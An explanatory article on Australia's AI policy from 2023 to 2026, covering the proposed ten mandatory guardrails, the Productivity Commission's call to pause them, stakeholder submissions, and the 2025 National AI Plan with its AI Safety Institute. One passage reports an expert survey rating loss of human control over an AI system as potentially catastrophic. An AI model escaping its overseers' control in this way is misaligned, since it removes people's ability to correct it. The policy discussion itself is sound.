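# Australia's 2025 National AI Plan and the retreat from mandatory AI guardrails

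## The 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten binding duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). It dropped them in December 2025, when it released a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead. In 2026 it partly reversed this decision and announced mandatory duties and a regulator for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The new policy had not become law by early December 2026.

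Australia had no general AI statute in 2023, when the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources first asked the public whether existing laws were enough. Businesses that used AI were subject to the same privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and workplace laws as everyone else, and to sector rules in areas such as medical devices and financial services.

### From discussion paper to proposal

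The Department of Industry, Science and Resources consulted on a discussion paper from 1 June to 4 August 2023 and received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), published in January, reported that almost all submissions called for government action, with broad agreement that voluntary commitments by companies would not be enough. Submitters disagreed about the legal form this action should take. Industry groups mostly wanted the government to amend existing laws or have regulators issue guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to ask for new laws or a dedicated AI Act, like those then under way in the European Union (EU), Canada and Korea.

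In the same document the government conceded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", but it promised only to consider and consult on mandatory guardrails, without committing to any. Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, was less cautious in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, where he said Australians wanted "stronger guardrails to manage higher-risk AI". Five hundred submissions from people who chose to write are weak evidence of what Australians want, but they are better evidence that industry also expected the law to change somehow.

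The Department of Industry, Science and Resources appointed a temporary AI Expert Group to work out the options. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, reports in *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) that the group led the work and that three of the centre's own professors were members: Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson. The work resulted in the department's proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which Husic launched on 5 September. In it, the department called the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

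### What counted as high-risk AI

An AI system could fall under the guardrails because of its use. Here the department preferred principles to a list. An organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar weight
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
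- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

A sixth principle concerned the severity and extent of all these harms. It would have decided most cases, since almost any software can cause some minor harm. In the department's examples, software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, and an automated roster could be if it ignored employees' caring duties. A program that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets probably would not be, and neither would a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face.

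The EU and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. With a list, companies know whether the rules apply to them, but it can also catch harmless uses and miss new ones. Principles are more flexible but leave each organisation to judge its own case, at least initially. The department asked which approach people preferred and whether the government should ban some uses outright. It proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

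The guardrails would also have applied to general-purpose AI because of its capabilities. The department adapted a definition from a Canadian bill, under which general-purpose AI meant any model that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes. The department argued that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

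The reasoning is sound enough for the most powerful models, but the proposal covered many others. The department first said this category covered only "advanced, highly-capable" models, but eleven pages later it proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. Its definition set no minimum capability, so it would have included a small language model that runs on a laptop. The department also asked about narrower tests, such as a computing threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations or the advice of a scientific panel. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* raised concerns about the term for these models and quoted a passage that describes them as "AI systems", although the department defined models and systems differently.

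### The ten guardrails

The department proposed dividing duties under the guardrails between developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One company could be both. Ordinary end-users would have had no duties.

| Guardrail | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability process | Publish governance roles, staff training and a compliance strategy | Publish who oversees the system in use |
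| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, including those inherent in a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of the particular use |
| 3. Data governance and security | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and store it securely | Do the same for any data it adds |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the model against measures that suit its purpose, and keep refining it | Watch the system in operation for new risks |
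| 5. Human oversight | Build the system so that people can understand it and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Informing end-users | Build in ways to label AI-generated content | Tell people when AI decides about them or talks to them, and label content as best it can |
| 7. Ways to challenge AI | None listed | Set up an internal complaints process |
| 8. Openness along the supply chain | Explain the system's abilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
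| 9. Record keeping | Document design, data, training and tests | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before the system goes into use | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or a major change |

The split was meant to place each duty on whoever could deal with the risk. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool usually cannot inspect the training data, and the tool's maker cannot see what happens on the ward. But the boundary between the two roles was unclear. The definition of a developer included the word "adapt", so a bank that fine-tuned somebody else's model might have taken on all of a developer's duties. The department asked how much adaptation it should allow before that happened. It also asked what to do about open-source models, which anyone can alter once the developer releases them, whereas a developer that runs a model on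 its own servers keeps control of it.

Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Under the guardrail on records, any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the government. This duty concerned the companies to which the government returned in 2026.

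The tenth guardrail, which would have required conformity assessments, was the least settled. These assessments would check, before release and at intervals afterwards, that an organisation had met the other nine guardrails. The department left open whether developers would assess themselves or whether a third party or a government body would do it. The choice mattered because a certificate that a company issues to itself gives the public much less assurance than one from an independent assessor.

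### Prevention before release, remedies after harm

Lawyers call duties of this kind *ex ante* because they apply before anyone has come to harm. Most of the existing law that applies to AI is *ex post* and offers a remedy afterwards. If the CV scanner marked down women, a rejected applicant could complain under discrimination law. But she would first have to suspect that software made the decision, and then prove what it did, which is hard when even the employer may not know how it works. Her complaint would also tend to be against the employer, since many existing laws bind the business that uses AI and not the one that built it.

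The guardrails would have required the developer to check the training data for bias, test the scanner on different groups and pass an assessment before selling it. The employer would have had to tell applicants about the software and give them a way to complain. People could still have used the existing remedies, and the required records would have made that easier. Australia already takes this approach to medicines and medical devices, which manufacturers can sell only after meeting safety requirements.

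Unlike remedies, preventive rules impose compliance costs on every developer of high-risk AI, including those whose products would never have hurt anyone. The department's proposals paper gave no figure for these costs or for the harm that the guardrails would avert. It did repeat an estimate by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion to the economy.

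### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

On the same day, the government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, practical guidance that any Australian organisation using AI could choose to follow. A briefing by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*, describes the two documents as closely aligned. The alignment was deliberate, so that businesses could adopt the practices straight away and would have less to change if the guardrails became law.

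Husic supplied the best argument against stopping at guidance. Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* quotes him on the Responsible AI Index 2024, a study commissioned by the government's National AI Centre. It found that 78 per cent of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but this was correct in only 29 per cent of cases. On average, businesses followed 12 of 38 recommended practices. Guidance may help companies that overrate themselves to improve, but it gives outsiders no way to check whether they have. The figures are also a reason not to let companies decide for themselves whether their AI is high-risk.

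### Three legal routes

The guardrails needed a legal vehicle, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described three without choosing between them.

One option was to **amend existing laws one by one**. Each agency would review the laws it administered and add the guardrails where they were missing. Businesses and regulators would keep the regimes they knew, and a firm that worked in a single sector would be unlikely to face duplicate rules. But duties before release could apply only where a law already allowed for them, as the law on therapeutic goods does. The department also expected this option to be slow and uneven because some regulators lacked money or expertise and others had different priorities.

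Under the framework legislation option, Parliament would have passed one statute defining high-risk AI and setting out the guardrails, but these provisions would have taken effect only once other Acts were amended to refer to them. Existing regulators would then have enforced them using their existing penalties. This would have spared each agency from writing its own definitions, but it would have left the gaps between regimes open, and developers not covered by any existing law would have remained outside the guardrails.

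**A single AI Act** would impose the duties directly on developers and deployers across the whole economy. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce them. A sector's own law would take precedence where it already met the standard. The model was Canada's bill, which left out medical devices for this reason. The risks were overlap with other laws, friction between regulators, and the time and money that a new regulator needs.

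The choice of route could have decided whether the maker of the CV scanner had any duties at all, because only an AI Act was certain to cover it. The department's analysis also implicitly favoured an AI Act. It treated the gaps in the other two routes as inherent, but most of the drawbacks of an AI Act as fixable with good drafting.

Consultation ran for four weeks, until 4 October. The government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

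### The Senate committee

A committee of the Senate, the upper house of the federal Parliament, had been holding its own inquiry since March 2024. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party as chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens as deputy chair. The committee reported on 26 November and backed the department's third option, an AI Act. The first of the 13 recommendations in the Australian Senate's *Final report* (2024) was for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses of AI.

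The committee wanted high-risk AI defined by principles together with a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses, and it wanted the list to include general-purpose models, such as large language models. This would have answered the department's open question in the broadest way, by treating every such model as high-risk however it was used. The committee also asked that the definition clearly include AI that affects people's rights at work. Other recommendations went beyond the guardrails, including that developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training data and pay for them.

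Senators McGrath and Reynolds of the Coalition, the conservative opposition, dissented. Their *Dissenting report* treated an AI Act as a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They argued that an Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" when productivity was barely growing. They cited submissions from finance, governance and technology bodies that preferred existing frameworks, which show that industry shared the concern but do not measure an Act's effect on productivity. The senators flatly opposed only the recommendation on work, which they read as covering every use of AI by people at work, although the committee had referred to AI that affects workers' rights.

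McGrath and Reynolds also criticised the status quo. They quoted the government's January 2024 admission about the weakness of existing laws and called its inaction since then "a disgrace". At the end of 2024, the committee and its dissenters agreed that the law needed work but disagreed about whether to start by passing a new Act or amending existing ones. The government did not have to follow the committee's recommendations, and it did not table its reply until 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026).

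### A new minister

Labor won the federal election in May 2025 with the proposal still undecided. Husic, who had championed the guardrails, lost his ministry in the reshuffle. Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, attributed his removal to "factional power plays" within the party, so it is not evidence that the government had already turned against the guardrails. Senator Tim Ayres took over the industry, innovation and science portfolios on 13 May. He inherited a proposal for which the government had chosen neither a legal route nor a date. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, would soon recommend pausing it.

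## The 2025 dispute over new AI law: the Productivity Commission, industry and unions

The Productivity Commission recommended the pause on 5 August 2025, twelve weeks after Ayres became minister. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked it in December 2024 for five inquiries into productivity, because growth in the decade to 2020 was the slowest in 60 years. The interim report of one inquiry, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), began with AI. Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* reported that the government was then preparing to regulate AI, possibly through a dedicated AI Act. The law firm Allens told clients in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025) that the recommendations would be a significant shift in policy.

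### The argument for a pause

The Commission started from the claim that few of AI's risks are wholly new. Fraud, discrimination and faked images all existed before, and AI makes them cheaper and more common. Since Australia already had laws against most of these harms, the Commission wanted agencies to ask how much risk AI added in a particular use and whether the law could already deal with it. It recommended that the government:

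- finish, publish and act on its gap analyses, which are reviews of whether existing law covers a given AI risk, and begin any that were missing
- improve enforcement or amend existing law where a review found a gap
- consider AI-specific rules only where it could not adapt existing frameworks well enough and where technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct whatever technology is used, was not feasible
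- pause the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete

The Commission's main worry was that if the government imposed the guardrails before it knew where existing law fell short, companies might have to follow two sets of rules that achieved the same thing. The Commission also worried that ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude would count as high-risk AI by default, even if existing law controlled their uses well.

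The Commission cited studies of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, as evidence that regulation can deter investment. In one, venture investment in European technology firms fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States, and in another the number of new apps entering the market halved. But that law covers almost every business that handles personal data, so it is a poor guide to the effects of duties that apply only to high-risk AI. The Commission's evidence for Australia was complaints from companies about uncertainty, and it conceded that it could not tell how much these worries had reduced investment.

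The proposed pause had no end date. The Commission called the reviews urgent but set no deadline and gave no full list of the laws to review. In one heading, it said economy-wide regulation should wait until all the reviews were "complete and implemented". A government that had lost interest in the guardrails could have delayed them indefinitely while still following this advice.

### The tests applied to a medical device

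The Commission's best example was medical devices that use AI. Suppose a company wants to sell software that looks for tumours in scans. The added risk is that it misses a tumour, or works badly on patients unlike those in its training data. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which vets such devices before sale, had just reviewed its own rules and found them sound, though some definitions might need to change to fit AI. Under the Commission's tests, a few amendments would therefore be enough, with no new AI law. The regulator had also found close parallels in its rules to all ten guardrails, so the guardrails would have made the company prove much the same things twice.

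This is a fair objection to a badly drafted law, but the department's AI Act option would have avoided the problem by letting a sector's own law take precedence. Medical devices are also an unusually easy case, because few other products need this kind of approval.

The tests are harder to apply to the CV scanner from the 2024 proposal. Discrimination law is technology-neutral and already covers a biased scanner, so a reviewer could conclude that there is no gap. But a rejected applicant would struggle to find out what the software did. The reviewer would then have to decide whether a law is adequate when few of the people it protects can use it, and the Commission gave no standard for deciding this.

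The Commission cited sexual deepfakes as an example of a harm that needs a new law but not an AI law. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images were real or fake. The Commission gave no example of an AI use that had failed both tests and left the task of finding any to the reviews.

### What the $116 billion measured

Most news coverage of the interim report led with the Commission's estimate that AI could add $116 billion to Australia's gross domestic product (GDP). The Commission started from multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital combined. Published estimates of AI's contribution over a decade ranged from 0.5 per cent, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 13 per cent, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who compared AI with earlier technological revolutions.

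The Commission used Acemoglu's method, which multiplies the share of economic activity that AI affects by the productivity gain in that activity. It then changed two of his inputs.

| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
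| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the economy | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu took his 23 per cent from a study of computer vision at 2022 prices. The Commission argued that computing was rapidly getting cheaper and that not every firm had to build its own AI tools. It assumed that half of adoption would involve custom systems, which would pay for themselves in 50 per cent of cases, and half ready-made products, which would do so in 90 per cent, giving an average of 70 per cent. It also assumed that in half of all uses AI would save capital, such as laptops and office space, as well as labour. Both changes are reasonable, and most other studies give higher totals, but the even splits are only assumptions. The Commission stressed the uncertainty and said only that gains above 2.3 per cent were likely.

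The Commission converted this 2.3 per cent into labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by dividing it by labour's share of national income, 53 per cent. The result was 4.3 per cent. With Australia's GDP at $2.67 trillion, this means that by the end of the decade the economy would be about $116 billion a year larger than without AI, or $4,300 per person. The Commission loosely described this as extra GDP "over the next decade", and some readers took it for a ten-year total.

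The Commission acknowledged in an appendix that it had not been able to estimate the effect of AI reforms directly. Its model had an input for how often AI pays for itself but none for regulation. To use the $116 billion estimate to justify pausing the guardrails, the Commission would have needed to know how much of that gain they would prevent. Preventing 1 per cent of it would cost about $1.2 billion a year, and preventing 10 per cent about $12 billion. Either cost might be worth paying, depending on how much harm the guardrails averted, which the Commission had not estimated either.

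Even so, the Productivity Commission presented the estimate and the recommendation together. In its media release, Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide AI rules could limit "a potentially enormous growth opportunity". The estimate is a good reason to care about AI adoption, but not to prefer the existing-laws approach to the guardrails, since the gain might have been nearly as large under either.

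### Objections to the pause

Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) wrote *Submission to the Productivity Commission* for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They objected that the Commission had estimated the dollar value of AI's benefits but not of its harms, and they offered some estimates of their own. Australians lost more than $2 billion to scams in 2024, and losses rose by over a quarter in early 2025. The submission attributed the rise to AI and put its cost at around $500 million a year. AI is unlikely to have caused the whole increase, and the sum is small beside the Commission's $116 billion estimate of AI's benefits, but it should be compared with the cost of the guardrails, which is unknown.

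Their other main example was Robodebt, an automated government scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The government expected it to save $1.7 billion but paid $2.4 billion to the people affected. Davis and his co-authors admitted that Robodebt used a crude algorithm, not AI. It is still a useful case because existing law provided a remedy, but only years after the harm.

The institute agreed with the Commission that gap analyses were worth doing and that technology-neutral law was usually better, but it disagreed about the order of the work. It said reviewing all of Australian law would be "a Herculean task", whereas a quick review could cover the areas of greatest risk, most of which were already known. Meanwhile, the government could draft framework legislation with default definitions and rules that other laws could depart from. The institute also argued that waiting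 would prolong the uncertainty the Commission wanted to reduce.

Some of the Commission's own evidence supports the institute here. The Australian Information Industry Association had complained that unfinished legislation was making companies "wait and see", and the accounting software company MYOB had asked for clarity about the status and timing of the guardrails. The Commission replied that new rules create uncertainty too, since courts may have to interpret them, and that a stated preference for existing law would reassure investors immediately. But this is an argument for abandoning the guardrails, which would at least have told companies where they stood, whereas a pause would have left them uncertain.

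The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) rejected the pause and asked the government to treat the guardrails as a priority. Its objection is harder to dismiss as a simple wish for more regulation, since the council, which represents the legal profession, also supported the gap analyses, agreed that AI-specific rules should be a last resort and opposed a comprehensive AI Act. These positions are compatible because one of the department's three options in 2024 for introducing the guardrails was to add them to existing laws.

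Sheard, Suzor and other academics disputed the assumption that existing law could work on its own. They argued in *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3* that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply to them. On this view, an overarching AI law would make the other laws usable, for example by forcing companies to keep the records that a court would need. Two of the group, Nicolas Suzor and Kimberlee Weatherall, had served on the expert group behind the guardrails, so they were defending their own work. Their argument is still the best answer to the charge of duplication, since a duty to keep records serves a different purpose from a ban on discrimination.

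Good Ancestors, a charity concerned with humanity's long-term future, worried about more extreme risks. Its *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a separate consultation on cyber security, called for an AI Act and an AI safety institute. The charity had surveyed 64 experts on five threats, including the misuse of openly released models and the loss of human control over an AI system. For each threat, a large majority considered the government's current measures inadequate, including over 93 per cent for loss of control. The median respondent thought that loss of control, if it happened, would be catastrophic, which the survey defined as more than 1,000 deaths or $20 billion in costs.

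A survey by an advocacy group is weak evidence about how likely such events are, but it does reveal a problem with the Commission's method. The Commission assigned each review to the agency responsible for a particular use of AI. A dangerous general-purpose model has no particular use, so it is hard to say which agency would have reviewed it. Gradient Institute (2025), which researches AI safety, urged the government to set up a national body to monitor AI's capabilities and risks.

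### Business, unions and the Roundtable

The Productivity Commission received more than 700 submissions after its interim report. Its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), completed in December, lists participants' positions on the guardrails. The Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council of Australia, Amazon, National Australia Bank and the retail group Wesfarmers all favoured delaying mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete. DIGI, an association of large online platforms, wanted regulators to have the resources to work out how far existing laws already covered AI. The Governance Institute of Australia, a professional body for company secretaries and risk managers, was among those who opposed a delay.

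Many large companies, including Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank, had also told the government or the Commission that they already managed AI risks in ways similar to the guardrails. The Commission took this as a sign that the voluntary version was working. The companies' statements also suggest that mandatory guardrails would have cost them less than they feared, apart from the expense of proving compliance.

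The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) opposed the delay, but its main demand, which went beyond the guardrails, was that employers reach enforceable agreements with their workers before introducing AI. The Commission pointed out that the Fair Work Act already requires enterprise agreements to include a clause on consultation about major workplace changes, and that industry awards contain similar clauses. Unions replied that these clauses were not enough for AI, but employer groups disagreed. An employer can generally go ahead over its workers' objections once it has consulted them, whereas an agreement would give workers enforceable terms.

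The media and arts union, MEAA, rejected the pause because it wanted urgent rules on transparency, labelling and liability. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) also disputed the inquiry's premise that higher productivity leads to higher wages. The Commission's figure of $4,300 per person was an average and did not show who would receive the money. But the guardrails would not have redistributed that money, so this objection is a better argument for the ACTU's demand than for the guardrails.

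Husic, now a backbencher, kept arguing for an AI Act. He thought amending laws one by one would leave the government responding to each problem only after it appeared. Chalmers had called for a middle course between letting AI develop unchecked and pretending it was not happening, a description that both the Commission and its critics could accept.

The dispute reached the Economic Reform Roundtable, a three-day meeting of business, union and government leaders that Chalmers chaired in Canberra from 19 to 21 August. Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI* noted that the Commission's interim reports, released before the meeting, were expected to inform discussion there. Participants supported making AI a national priority but did not settle whether Australia needed an AI Act, which remained the government's decision.

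### The copyright exception

The Commission's opponents did win on copyright. In Australia, a developer needs permission to copy protected works to train a model. The Commission asked for feedback on an exception for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections of material. The exception would have let developers copy works without permission where the use was fair.

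Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council and former chief executive of the software company Atlassian, called the existing law a barrier to training or hosting models in Australia. The Commission thought an exception was unlikely to change much for large models, which were already available in Australia and were trained overseas, but that it might help research institutions and medical technology firms build smaller ones.

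Creators saw the proposal as legalising theft. Australian Screen Industry Guilds (2025) described AI as "built on the back of stolen intellectual property" and wanted a system of consent and payment in place before anyone assessed AI's economic benefits. According to MEAA, the government quickly ruled out weakening copyright law after the interim report appeared. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, formally refused the exception in October.

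In their final report, the commissioners called any change to copyright law premature and recommended three years of monitoring. Creators had the easier task because they were defending a right they already held, while supporters of the guardrails were asking Parliament for new ones. Their victory was limited, however, because Australian copyright law does not apply to AI training overseas, where most of it takes place.

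### The final report

By the time the Productivity Commission delivered its final report on 10 December 2025, the government had released the National AI Plan and dropped the guardrails. The commissioners welcomed the decision and no longer needed to recommend a pause, so they named the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of regulation to consider only as a last resort.

They also relaxed one of their tests for AI-specific rules. In August, they would accept such rules only where technology-neutral law was not feasible. In December, they would also accept them where such law was feasible but could not adequately reduce the risk. The commissioners accepted the argument by Sheard and her colleagues that AI-specific legislation might sometimes be needed to make existing laws work, but they wanted gap analyses to prove the need in each case.

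The commissioners' new objection was that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and record keeping, and so did not directly prevent harm. This is true of most safety regulation. Their example of justified technology-specific law was the design rules that car models must meet before anyone can import them, which also apply before an accident has happened.

The international evidence had shifted too. In August the Commission described AI-specific regulation as "still rare". For the final report it examined the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and counted US states separately. Places with broad AI laws accounted for 35 per cent of the group's GDP, and places with narrower ones for another 16 per cent. The Commission correctly concluded that there was no consensus, but places with some AI-specific law together produced just over half of the OECD's GDP.

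The gap analyses were still far from complete. The commissioners knew of three finished reviews, by the health department, the Therapeutic Goods Administration and the Treasury, and they urged other agencies to begin immediately. In August the Commission had wanted these reviews to determine whether Australia needed the guardrails, but the government had made its decision without waiting for them.

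## The National AI Plan and the reactions to it

The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The Plan has three goals, with three actions under each. "Capture the opportunity" covers digital infrastructure, Australian AI research and business, and foreign investment, especially in data centres. "Spread the benefits" covers AI adoption by small firms, training for workers and better public services. The last goal, "Keep Australians safe", covers regulation in actions 7 to 9.

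The law firm Mallesons told clients in *Australia's AI Plan* that the guardrails would not go ahead, though the government had not explicitly ruled out an AI Act. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, noted that, according to the web page for the 2024 consultation, feedback on the guardrails had helped form the Plan. Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, complained that the government now relied on existing laws without acknowledging that this contradicted its earlier position. He had a point, because the 2024 proposals paper had judged existing legal frameworks inadequate for AI, while the Plan described them as strong.

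### How existing laws were meant to cope

In the Plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources leaves AI harms to the agencies that already regulate each field. Each regulator deals with the harms it finds under its own law. If that law falls short, the regulator reports the gap to a new AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests models, collects evidence and advises ministers. Ministers then decide whether to propose changing the law.

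The Treasury had already reviewed consumer law. It found that people who buy AI products have the same protections as people who buy anything else, and it suggested minor clarifications, which the government promised to discuss with the states.

The measures listed in the chapter differed greatly in legal force:

| Status in December 2025 | Main measures |
|---|---|
| In force | Consumer law; enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act; criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes made or shared without consent; safety rules for medical software |
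| Under review | Privacy law; copyright law; limits on "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images; reforms to tackle algorithmic bias |
| Voluntary | Six recommended practices for businesses that adopt AI; a guide to labelling AI-generated content |

The plan gave half a sentence to algorithmic bias, one of the main reasons for the guardrails. Labelling, which the sixth guardrail would have required, became a recommendation. The 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard was also dropped, and Mallesons told clients that newer guidance had replaced it.

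The department set no deadline for reporting gaps, did not require anyone to publish them, and gave no test for when a gap would justify a new law. But it said the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary "to address bad actors or broader harms". The advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, in its *Media Release* (2025), welcomed this promise but called it "not good enough" to keep people safe, and asked for separate AI legislation.

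### The AI Safety Institute

The government had announced the AISI on 25 November, a week before the Plan. The institute covers "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how developers build and train it, and "downstream" harms to people once somebody uses it. For upstream risks, it tests models, publishes research and works with similar bodies abroad. For downstream harms, it mostly shares information with the regulators responsible.

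Ministers were inconsistent about the extent of this remit. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The Plan instead gave it the job of helping existing regulators ensure compliance. The Australian Government (2026) settled the matter in its March 2026 reply to the Senate committee, which stated that the institute "will not be a regulator". The institute could advise a regulator to act against a company but could not itself issue fines. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland expected that its staff would have to negotiate with AI companies for access to their models.

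According to the reply, the institute would receive $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, or about $7.5 million a year, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher, told Information Age that the institute would need money for computing as well as staff to examine the most capable models. AAP's *AI on a budget* compared its resources unfavourably with those of its overseas peers. Ayres replied that the British and Canadian institutes also sat inside government departments and that the Australian one would grow stronger over time. This addressed the institute's independence better than its funding.

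The institute replaced a planned permanent AI Advisory Body of outside experts, which Husic had announced in 2024. In December 2025 the industry department told Senator Jane Hume that the appointments "will not proceed". Ayres's office told the news site InnovationAus, in a statement quoted by Startup Daily, that "a more dynamic and responsible approach" had superseded the proposal.

The Senate then ordered the government to release documents about the decision. Information Age's *Govt spent 200k on AI group before axing it* reported that officials had spent 15 months and nearly $200,000 cutting almost 300 applicants to a shortlist of 12. The government later instructed officials to blame the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI". Werner's (2026) *Australia Scraps Planned AI Advisory Body After 15-Month Recruitment Process* credited the story to ABC News. The money was trivial by government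 standards, and the loss of independent advice mattered more because the AISI belongs to the same department that promotes AI adoption.

### An illustration: the CV scanner

Suppose an employer uses the CV scanner from the 2024 proposal to decide whom to interview. A hundred men and a hundred women with similar qualifications apply. The software marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have had children, and selects 30 men and 15 women.

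Under the guardrails, the developer would have had to test the scanner on different groups before selling it, which should have revealed that it selected women half as often as men. The employer would have had to monitor the overall results in use. Neither duty would have guaranteed a fair scanner, because the industry department never said how large a disparity would fail an assessment.

Discrimination law protects a rejected applicant, since a rule that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it disadvantages women and is not reasonable. But she would need the figures for all 200 applicants to prove her case. The Fair Work Act also bans employers from refusing someone a job because of their sex, but a rule about career gaps may not breach that ban, because the employer applied it to men too.

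From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they largely automate, if these affect people's rights or interests, and what personal information they use. A job applicant could then learn that an employer uses software to screen CVs, but not how it scored hers. A 2022 review of the Act proposed a right to request meaningful information about such decisions. The government is considering this right as part of its work on automated decisions in government services, so it may not help people who apply to private companies.

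The risk of a lawsuit gives a careful employer some reason to test its scanner anyway, but the risk is small if applicants rarely find out what happened. Dana McKay of RMIT University made this point about AI harms in general in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2025), a collection of academics' comments. She welcomed the use of existing rules against technology companies, which she thought had long escaped them, but warned that this could place "a very high burden" of proof on the people who know least about technology.

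### Academics and safety advocates

Other academics preferred relying on existing laws. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, thought this would help avoid the gaps and overlaps that often come with laws for new technologies. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia doubted that anyone could define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. The very broad definition of general-purpose AI in the 2024 proposal gives his view some support.

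Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney also welcomed the plan to amend existing laws but did not believe the government would carry it out. In 2024, the Treasury had consulted on a ban on unfair trading practices and on new competition rules that might restrain AI providers. Neither had become law, and the Treasury had not published the submissions on competition. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, listed a longer backlog of reforms, including privacy rights, copyright, automated decisions by government and a digital duty of care, which would make online platforms responsible for preventing harm. They said the government's confidence in existing law would be more credible if it had a plan for this backlog.

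These criticisms are more damaging than a general preference for an AI Act, because relying on existing laws works only if the government amends them when it finds gaps. Legal researchers Bello y Villarino and Fraser added in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* that so many unfinished reforms were a poor way to give business certainty, one of the government's stated aims.

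Jessica Russ-Smith of the Australian Catholic University and two colleagues went further in an article for The Conversation, republished by Startup Daily. They compared regulating technology companies through old laws to "whack-a-mole", because the companies adapt while the law tries to catch up. They also argued that companies move to countries with weaker rules and that Australia was now one of those countries, but they named no AI company that had moved there for this reason. They made a better case for rules that do not depend on individuals, such as the rejected applicant, having to sue rich companies.

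Goldenfein and his colleagues also called the decision to drop the guardrails out of step with public opinion, because more than 75 per cent of Australians wanted AI regulation. They did not name the survey or describe its sample or question, so the figure is hard to assess. Even if it is accurate, it does not show that the public wanted the guardrails, because someone who wants AI regulated might be content with a stronger Privacy Act, which the government had also promised. A survey that tested the claim would have to ask people to choose between amending existing laws and imposing new duties before release.

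Many of the Plan's critics had wanted a safety institute and welcomed this one. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, responded "Bravo!" A week later he asked why the government had backtracked on regulation. He said that it did not let the drug industry regulate itself, and that it had acted on social media only after the platforms had harmed young people. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called the institute "welcome and necessary" but said its advice had to feed into rules with "real teeth".

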